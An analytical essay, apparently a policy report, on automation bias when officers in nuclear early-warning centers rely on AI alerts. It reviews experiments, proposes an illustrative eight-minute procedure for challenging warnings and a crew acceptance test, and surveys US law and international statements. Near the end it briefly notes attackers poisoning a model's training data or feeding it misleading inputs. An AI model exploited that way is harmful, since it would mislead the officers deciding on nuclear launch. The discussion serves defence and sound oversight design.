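An officer who thought an attack was 5% likely, saw an AI report of 95% and settled on 50% would have given the advice a weight of 0.5. Averaging like this often works for counting cells, where two people look at the same image and make different random mistakes. It works poorly for judging an attack, because an officer should change the estimate only as far as the AI's new evidence warrants. If the AI has no new evidence, its confidence is a weak reason to move from 5% to 50%.

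Rosbach and colleagues also found that people with more experience and more confidence in their own unaided estimates relied less on the AI. In the earlier experiments they reviewed, time pressure had no consistent effect. People relied more on automation when time was short in one experiment, and less in another. The time needed to check the advice may explain some of the difference, since a person who can verify an answer quickly has less need to trust it.

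In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles and showed them an AI's answer either before or after they gave their own. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's answer first were significantly faster than those who saw it afterward and, in some conditions, just as accurate. Overreliance on the AI rose slightly under time pressure among people who answered first, so answering first did not fully protect them from it.

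The study closest to responding to a technical alarm is a randomized trial with simulated spacecraft. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) had people diagnose faults with help from an AI agent called Daphne. In one session, Daphne used words to describe how likely each fault was. In the other, it gave numbers and detailed justifications. Daphne's diagnoses were very uncertain for half the faults.

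Participants did worse when Daphne's diagnosis was uncertain, but more detailed explanations reduced the drop in performance. Dutta and colleagues changed the numbers and the justifications together, so their result does not show which helped. It still gives some support to stating a warning's probability as a number along with the evidence for it. However, the result concerns uncertain diagnoses, and officers would find a confident but wrong one much harder to catch.

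Questions and messages also take attention away from a decision. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, tested 42 Navy subjects on a simulation of redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Although she had repeatedly told them that answering chat messages was their least important task, many answered every message before dealing with an urgent missile task. People who were still replying ten seconds after an urgent task appeared tended to score lower overall, though the correlation was modest (−0.29) and she had not planned the analysis in advance.

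Participants in a warning conference ask many questions, and their requests for evidence can slow down the officer who has to find it. However, Cummings cites other research in which messages about the current task were less disruptive than irrelevant ones. Someone else could take the calls while the officer compares the sensors.

In a 2004 paper on automation bias, Cummings argued against high levels of automation in time-critical military command because decision aids there can't be perfectly reliable.

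The experiments resemble a warning center in different ways:

| Experiment | Main similarity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tao | A false nuclear alarm with under two minutes to decide | 68% of participants had no relevant expertise |
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | Identifying a military object in seconds | No colleagues to call and no real consequences |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Military personnel using a replica of a real system | A decision to strike, with no incoming attack |
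| Rosbach and colleagues | Experts reading images under a time limit | Errors and correct cases were both common |
| *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* | The order of advice and judgment varied under time pressure | Logic puzzles |
| Dutta and colleagues | Diagnosing a technical fault from uncertain advice | A spacecraft, with no adversary |
| Cummings | Navy subjects handling urgent tasks and messages | Control of one's own missiles |

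### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to have officers judge the evidence before they see the machine's label. They then have their own view to compare with the label, and a record of that first judgment. The judgment would not be fully independent, though, because even if the display withheld the word "missile" for 20 seconds, officers would know from the alarm that software had found something.

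Deciding before seeing the machine's advice takes time, as Swaroop and colleagues found with their puzzles. It can also make people stubborn. An officer who has already attributed a warning to sunlight may defend that answer even when the radar supports the machine. A first judgment given as a probability would be easier to revise than a yes or no.

A forced pause makes people wait before they can see or accept the machine's answer. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar designs with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. They compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people wait for the AI's answer, ask for it, or make their own decision first. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but they mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. People also liked the most effective designs least.

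A 30-second pause would take less than 2% of an ICBM's half-hour flight. For a missile launched from a submarine near the coast, which radar might detect only three to seven minutes before impact, it would take 7% to 17% of that warning time. Crews who dislike the pause may just wait for the button to unlock. Giving them a task, such as calling the radar site, would make better use of the time.

Displaying an AI's uncertainty helps only if people use it. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing an AI's confidence helped people trust it more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make joint human-AI decisions more accurate. Tao's participants were given a 67% chance of attack, which left a one in three chance of no attack, yet almost a third of those with a previously reliable AI launched.

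A display of high confidence can also increase reliance without good reason. West Point cadets followed the "extensively tested" adviser almost twice as often as the other adviser, although it was no more accurate in the experiment. Their response would have been sensible if the label had been true. An agency that puts such a label on its software therefore needs test results to support it.

Practice on planted errors has the most encouraging evidence. In Tao's experiment, the AI's advice seemed to lose its effect after one obvious failure. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found something similar in 2008 with 24 people running a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the decision aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, though the training did not eliminate the risk of following a wrong diagnosis.

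Tao's participants may have simply stopped believing the AI rather than learned to check it. The final crisis tested only wrong advice, so either response would have led to the same choice. To tell the two apart, trainers need to mix correct and incorrect warnings and count both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected ones. They also need to vary the errors, because officers who have practiced only on absurd warnings may not recognize a plausible false one.

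Airport security services plant errors during real work by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. A warning center should plant errors only on separate training equipment. Simulated data on live screens caused the alarm of November 1979, and an officer who knew that some attacks on the screen were drills would have a ready reason to dismiss a real one.

### Distrust after frequent false alarms

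Frequent false alarms can teach people to ignore true ones. In an experiment that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton published in 1995, people heard alarms while working on another task. The alarms were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, so when a quarter were real, they responded to roughly a quarter. An officer who did this when 1% of alarms were real would investigate one alarm in 100 and leave 99% of real attacks uninvestigated.

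Doctors show a similar habit with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many overrides were probably correct, since the software often warned of minor risks. But doctors who routinely dismiss alerts may also dismiss a serious one.

Air traffic control is a more hopeful example. Wickens and colleagues studied 495 collision alerts at five American control centers in 2009, and nearly half were false. Controllers at the centers with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones and no slower to respond to them. They had often acted before the alert sounded, because they could see the aircraft on their own displays. This suggests that direct access to sensor data protects against distrust as well as overreliance, because people who can check an alarm quickly don't have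 to decide in advance whether to believe it.

Rejecting correct machine advice can be deadly, as can believing a false alarm. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favor of their own wrong judgment. A rule that people should always overrule the machine when they disagree with it would not have saved the aircraft.

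Filters that remove false tracks should reduce this kind of distrust, because more of the remaining alarms will deserve attention. But they also make alarms rarer, and crews come to rely more on the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Improving the software therefore lowers the risk that crews ignore an alarm but raises the risk that they miss an event, and they may need more practice after an upgrade than before it.

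### Rank and blame

Officers may have a personal incentive to pass a warning on. Suppose superiors would punish an officer 100 times as severely for rejecting a real warning as for forwarding a false one. An officer who cared only about punishment would then forward any warning with more than about a 1% chance of being real. The penalties in STRATCOM's instruction create a milder form of this incentive, and Petrov's superiors reprimanded him even though he was right.

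Forwarding a doubtful warning does little harm if officers report their doubts with it. But each person may leave out the doubts to avoid blame and assume that somebody higher up will check. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that military decision aids are especially prone to accountability problems. Officers have little reason to examine the track themselves if everyone involved can say that the computer identified the missile.

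Accountability can reduce automation bias, depending on what people are held accountable for. In a flight simulation published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed wrong advice less often. The effect on career officers could be quite different, since the students faced only an interview. Still, a command that judged its crews mainly on speed would give them little reason to check the machine's advice.

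Rewarding officers for being right would reward those who reject every warning without checking it, because every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false. Commanders would do better to judge officers on which checks they made, what the checks showed and whether they reported the results honestly.

Superiors also influence how much their staff trust a machine. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it was precise, when humans kept some control and when international bodies oversaw it. The survey measured attitudes toward hypothetical systems, and officers might act differently during an alarm. Lushenko adds that people sometimes trust AI because they see others using it, and that leaders set the norms their subordinates follow.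 A commander who publicly relies on the software may therefore discourage staff from voicing doubts, even without ordering them to keep quiet.

Evidence from other professions shows that junior staff often fail to contradict their superiors. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which crew errors played a part. In 31 of them, someone failed to notice or challenge another crew member's mistake. The review included only accidents, so it did not count flights on which a first officer spoke up and prevented one.

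Two hospital experiments suggest that people are more likely to challenge an order when they know enough to recognize an error and can check with colleagues. In 1966, Hofling and colleagues had a caller posing as a doctor they didn't know telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug, and 21 of the nurses set out to give it. In 1977, Rank and Jacobson repeated the test with a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues, and two of 18 were ready to comply. The studies were a decade apart, however, and attitudes to doctors may also have changed.

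Junior officers may find it easier to contradict a machine than a colonel, who could take offense or give them a poor performance review. It becomes harder once a superior has accepted the machine's answer, because the junior officer then has to contradict both. No public experiment seems to have tested this with warning officers. Researchers could run a simulated alarm in which the AI gives a wrong label and a senior officer endorses it for half the crews but stays silent for the other half. They could then compare how many junior officers in each group report that a radar has detected nothing.

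## A timed procedure for challenging a warning, and how to test it

Crews will probably use these remedies during an alarm only if they have practiced them under a time limit. The eight-minute exercise below illustrates one way to do that. It does not describe any military's actual doctrine or procedure.

The exercise starts when an infrared satellite detects what looks like an ICBM launch from another continent, and it lasts about a quarter of the missile's flight. The four participants are an operator at the satellite ground station, a challenge officer at the warning center, the command director and the commander. The challenge officer is an invented post whose only job is to check the report. A radar should be able to detect the missile in the seventh minute. This timing is optimistic, since radar detection can take up to 15 minutes, but it lets crews practice the whole sequence.

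| Minute | Who acts, and the check | On the screen | If the check fails or finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator watches the infrared clip, writes down the chance that it shows a missile, and releases the report | The clip, the track and the satellite's status, with no label for the first 20 seconds | No clip: the report carries the mark "image not seen." No moving spot: it carries the mark "doubtful" |
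| 2 | The challenge officer reads the test log and calls any crew running a test | The route the data took and the software version | No answer: "exercise not ruled out." An empty log: little change |
| 3 | The challenge officer looks for a detection by a second satellite | Each satellite's own detections and coverage | No coverage: no change. Coverage but no detection: strong evidence against a launch |
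| 4 | The challenge officer checks the track's speed, the sun's position and any launch notices | Speed, path and angle to the reflected sunlight | An impossible speed or an aligned sun adds a mark but never deletes the track |
| 5 | The command director asks the radar site whether its radar is working | When and where the radar should detect the missile | No answer: the director calls another site and treats the first as unknown |
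| 6 | The director polls the command posts, starting with the most junior officer | The marks and the operator's first estimate | A silent post counts as "nothing heard," not as agreement |
| 7 | The radar crew reports | The radar's own track, or "working, nothing detected" | Radar not due yet: the due time goes up with the report |
| 8 | The commander grades the warning and reads out the main dissent | The grade, the probability and any unfinished checks | No grade: the report goes up as CONCERN |

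The clip comes first because the operator can judge it in seconds, before the machine's label influences them. The test log comes next because test data can look perfect on every later screen. In a real alarm, staff would do several checks at once, but doing them one at a time lets trainers see which ones a crew skips.

A missile from a nearby submarine would leave time for only the first two or three checks.

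### A false warning and a real one

In the false run, the satellite reports one missile rising from a foreign missile field shortly after dawn, during a crisis. With the crisis figures from the earlier worked example, the probability of an attack given this alarm alone is 91%. The operator sees a bright spot that drifts without speeding up, writes down 40% and releases the report. The software then displays its label, "missile, 94%."

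The test log is empty. In the third minute, the challenge officer finds that a second satellite covers the area but has detected nothing. If that satellite misses launches as rarely as the radar in the earlier example, the chance of attack falls to about 33%. The sun, a bank of cloud and the first satellite also line up to within 7°. If such an alignment is ten times as common in false alarms as in real launches, the chance falls further, to about 5%.

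The radar crew confirms that its radar is working. In the sixth minute an intelligence officer objects that the adversary has been dispersing its mobile launchers for a week. The director records the objection but does not change the estimate, because such signs are already included in the crisis figure. The radar then detects nothing, and the chance of attack drops to about 1 in 400. The commander grades the warning NO, the operator sends a cancellation, and crews keep watching until a missile would have landed.

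The real run begins in the same crisis, also at 91%, but with three missiles on the screen. Trainers have added two complications. The log lists a test in progress, so the challenge officer calls the test crew and has them stop it, but the missiles stay on the screen. The first radar site doesn't answer, and the director loses 20 seconds reaching another. A second satellite has also detected the missiles, but it shares software with the first, so its report only doubles the odds and raises the chance to about 95%.

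One duty officer doubts the warning, reasoning that nobody would start a war with only three missiles, much as Petrov reasoned about five. The doubt goes on the report. A radar with its own software then tracks all three missiles toward North America. This detection multiplies the odds of an attack by 100, raising the probability to 99.95%, and the commander reports YES with the doubt attached.

The challenge adds almost no time in this run, because the command posts have had the report since the first minute and the commander would have waited for the radar anyway. It would add more in a surprise attack, because with the calm-time prior of 1 in a million, the same evidence gives only about a 66% chance of an attack. The commander would probably report CONCERN until another independent radar raised that chance above 99%.

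### Why a doubt marks a report and does not hold it

Suppose five people could each delay a report, and each wrongly doubted 5% of true warnings. If their mistakes were independent, together they would delay about 23% of true warnings. An adversary would also need to mislead only one of them to delay a warning. In the exercise, a doubt is therefore sent with the report and cannot delay it. It can only block the word "confirmed," which nobody may use while it is unclear whether the two sensors are independent.

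STRATCOM's 2011 instruction has a similar arrangement for missiles aimed at forces overseas. The second step in its two-action release can be as simple as pressing the same button again. Hayes notes that this differs from the two-person rule. One operator takes both actions, so the second press can't reveal that the operator's belief is mistaken. Requiring the operator to enter a probability instead would be more useful.

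Dropping the second action in a crisis probably saves only a second or two per report. A site that drops it should tag its reports so that officers further up know these reports were checked less.

The instruction relies on cancellation to correct errors that get through. Crews must cancel false reports, and they must also cancel duplicates when they have reported one missile under two track numbers. If a system fault keeps producing false reports, crews can shut off their outgoing messages until somebody fixes the fault.

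This is a good model for the exercise because it lets a report go out quickly without making it final. AI complicates the process because, by the time the cancellation arrives, a fusion program may have merged the false report into a track and a language model may have put it in a summary. The cancellation therefore also has to reach those programs, and they have to withdraw whatever they built on the report.

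### How dissent travels, and what happens when time runs out

Podvig complained that in June 1980 no checklist let officers declare that they did not trust the machine. In the exercise, every report has a space for dissent. Officers enter their post, what they observed and what would settle the matter, such as "Alaska radar crew: radar working, nothing detected, missile due by 14:07." Superiors can reply underneath but cannot delete or reword the entry.

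The commander reads out only the objections that would change the grade if they were right, because a president with a few minutes to decide could not use a long list. The rest stay on the screen.

Polling the posts also brings out doubts nobody has volunteered. Under the instruction, a crew that polls a conference and gets no answer from a participant announces "Nothing Heard" and moves on to the next. Without a record of the silence, a commander could mistake a dead telephone line for consent.

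If the commander has given no grade after eight minutes, the report goes up as CONCERN with a list of unfinished checks. With a default of YES, a malfunction would be reported as an attack if the crew was too slow to identify it, and a default of NO would give an adversary a reason to jam the telephones. CONCERN allows steps that officers can reverse, such as sending bomber crews to their aircraft, but does not support a launch.

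### An acceptance test

A procedure like this could seem sensible but fail when real crews use it. Before a warning center adopts an AI system, testers should measure whether crews using the system can reject false warnings and still believe true ones.

The testers would plant true and false warnings in simulated shifts, on equipment with no link to the live system. Most of each shift would be routine launches, because crews who know that half of all alarms are real will behave differently from crews who expect none. Some of the false warnings should be crude and some realistic. Each crew would work under three conditions in random order: with older software and no AI, with the AI's label alone, and with the label plus the evidence and the eight-minute procedure.

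The usual formula for the number of trials is:

n = z²p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected rate, d is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate a 90% rate of correct rejection to within 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 140 false warnings. Testers also need about 140 true ones, because a crew that rejected everything would get a perfect score on the false warnings. Testing three conditions takes 840 trials. If each trial takes 20 minutes, including a debriefing, 20 crews could finish in about 14 hours each.

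That is the minimum, because trials by the same crew are not fully independent. A careless crew tends to fail several of its seven false warnings in each condition. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between a crew's trials, the requirement rises by 60%, to about 220 warnings, or 32 crews. Comparing conditions also takes more trials than estimating a single rate. Testers would need about 200 false warnings in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 90%.

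The pass marks below are illustrative.

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| False warnings graded NO within eight minutes | At least 90%, and no fewer than without AI |
| True warnings graded NO | Fewer than 2% |
| True warnings still at CONCERN after independent radar confirmation | Fewer than 10% |
| Median time to a grade | No longer than without AI |
| Dissents that reach the commander with their reasons intact | At least 95% |

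Testers should count CONCERN separately, or crews could pass by giving that grade to everything. A test this size is barely large enough to check the 2% limit. Even if crews wrongly rejected none of 140 true warnings, their real rate of wrong rejections could still be slightly above 2%.

Testing crews without the AI as well as with it can change the decision about whether to buy the software. Suppose crews reject 80% of false warnings without AI and 60% when they see only its label. The software then makes them worse at this task, however accurate it is on average. If also showing them the evidence raises the figure to 90%, the military should buy the software only with the evidence display.

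Testers also need to check whether crews use the evidence. They can give two groups of crews the same label and confidence, but show one group a radar track and the other a working radar that has detected nothing. If both groups reject the warning about equally often, the evidence is not affecting their decisions, and the output is not contestable in practice.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on both the AI and its operators. Crews should therefore take part of the test at the end of a night shift. Even a good result would leave doubts. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wrote for the Arms Control Association that exercises are crucial but insufficient, and that no current model or simulation can capture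 the whole of nuclear command, control and communications in a real crisis.

### What laws and agreements require

American law on AI in nuclear command mainly addresses the point where a president's decision becomes an order. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense authorization act, names three nuclear safeguards that AI should not compromise: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. It also says AI could strengthen the security of early-warning networks, but does not address whether anyone can check a warning before the president decides.

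The next year's act became law on 18 December 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* explains that Section 6602 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track and evaluate how well their AI performs. This includes documenting the AI's limitations, data provenance and continuing tests, according to the advocacy group ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. Such records could help an analyst check an intelligence assessment in advance. It is less clear that the provision would cover a missile classifier run by a military warning unit.

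In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft text for 2027 that goes further, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." For autonomous weapons and military AI, it would require that the people in control have adequate monitoring data and a way to intervene, and that the data and logic behind target selection be recorded. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could supply realistic cases for an acceptance test.

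The draft leaves gaps. It does not ban using AI to target nuclear weapons, as a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. It would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The draft was also some way from becoming law. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

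International statements are even narrower. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch, but Shanahan notes that the agreement is nonbinding. He also says that the draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version did not.

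Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding on military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. At the same summit, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement laid out no steps for managing them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

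A military could comply with all these statements even if its crews failed every measure in the acceptance test. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

Several proposals would help with that. The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends that STRATCOM and other agencies write a standard framework for assessing the risks of AI in NC3. It also recommends adding the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, to the council that oversees nuclear modernization. Its advice on testing is the closest to an acceptance test, but it sets no pass mark. Shanahan would require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. In the case of the Chinese ship, a disclosure on the first page might have prompted a closer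 look sooner.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) proposes that every nuclear-armed state hold regular independent reviews of how its systems might fail, and that these reviews now cover AI. It warns that older reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, such as that systems behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. These reviews would be a good time to repeat the acceptance test, which a center should also repeat after any major software update.

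States could share the design of such a test without revealing their results. Hayes considers sharing warning procedures a minimum starting point for avoiding nuclear war, and he notes that the United States and its adversaries lack even a common vocabulary for early warning. Sharing test designs may be practical because some AI testing practices are already public. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this to AI's commercial origins. Governments can refer to public practices in an agreement more easily than to classified programs.

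### Whether built-in doubt weakens deterrence

Deterrence depends on an adversary expecting retaliation, so training officers to question warnings might seem to invite attack. An adversary who knew about the exercise could plan around it, for example by striking in calm times, when the evidence in the real run would leave the commander 66% confident that an attack was under way.

How much this would help the attacker depends on whether the country could still retaliate after being hit. Shanahan notes that experts regard submerged submarines and mobile launchers as the forces most likely to survive a first strike. A few minutes of American hesitation would not expose submarines at sea. The objection is stronger for a country that keeps most of its weapons at known sites. It would also be stronger for the United States if AI ever let an adversary track submarines reliably, which Shanahan considers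 a serious danger.

The exercise limits the harm that doubting a warning can cause. The report goes out in the first minute regardless of what anyone thinks of it, and CONCERN lets commanders protect their forces while the checks continue.

Deception is a danger with or without the exercise. The Federation of American Scientists' memo warns that attackers could poison a model's training data or feed it misleading inputs to distort early-warning analysis. Someone trying to provoke a launch would prefer a crew that trusts its screen without checking, because deceiving a crew that checks requires keeping two satellites, a radar and a test log consistent. Jamming the radar is a poor substitute, since an unexplained outage raised the chance of attack to 98% in the earlier crisis example.

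These replies don't fully answer the objection. If an adversary learned exactly which checks lead a commander to grade a warning NO, it could concentrate on faking the results of those checks. A military should therefore make public that its crews challenge warnings, but vary the order and weight of the checks and keep both secret.

### Whether launch on warning should end

Another criticism is that no screen or drill can make an eight-minute judgment a safe basis for starting a nuclear war, so leaders should give up launch on warning. Former defense secretary William Perry has long argued for ending that policy. AI may strengthen the case. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI could shorten decision time until people have to rely on it to keep up, and Shanahan writes that a real crisis may leave no time to question how AI shaped the intelligence.

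The odds in the real run also support this view. Suppose a mistaken launch would do 1,000 times as much harm as waiting out a real attack and responding with the forces that survived. By the decision rule described earlier, a launch would then need odds of at least 1,000 to 1 that the attack was real. The real run reached nearly 2,000 to 1, but only if the radar was independent of the satellites. Suppose instead that one false satellite alarm in ten came from a fault that also produced a matching radar track, as stray test data might. The radar's confirmation would multiply the odds by about 9 instead of 100, and the final odds would be below 200 to 1. Officers cannot find out within eight minutes which of these figures is right.

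Defenders of launch on warning reply that the option protects the roughly 400 American land-based missiles, which sit in silos at known locations. An attacker who might hit only empty silos has less reason to strike. Waiting also risks letting the first warheads kill the president or cut communications. These are real drawbacks, but the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States does not rely on launching under attack for a credible response. If so, the country would lose some missiles by waiting but could still retaliate.

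The critics seem to be right about the launch decision. The exercise can show that a warning is false, or at least doubtful, but it can't make a confirmed warning certain enough to justify an irreversible act. There is also a danger that leaders would treat a well-tested procedure as a reason to keep a policy they would otherwise reconsider.

The exercise would still be useful if a country ended launch on warning. After a warning, bomber crews would still go to their aircraft and command planes would still take off, and an adversary might respond to what it saw. The decision would not change other countries' policies, so their officers would still face the same deadline. A president who had promised to wait could also break that promise if an alarm seemed convincing.

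Crews would also do better without the deadline. They could wait for the slowest radar, call back a site that had not answered, and check whether sensors had detected any nuclear explosions when the first warheads were due to land.
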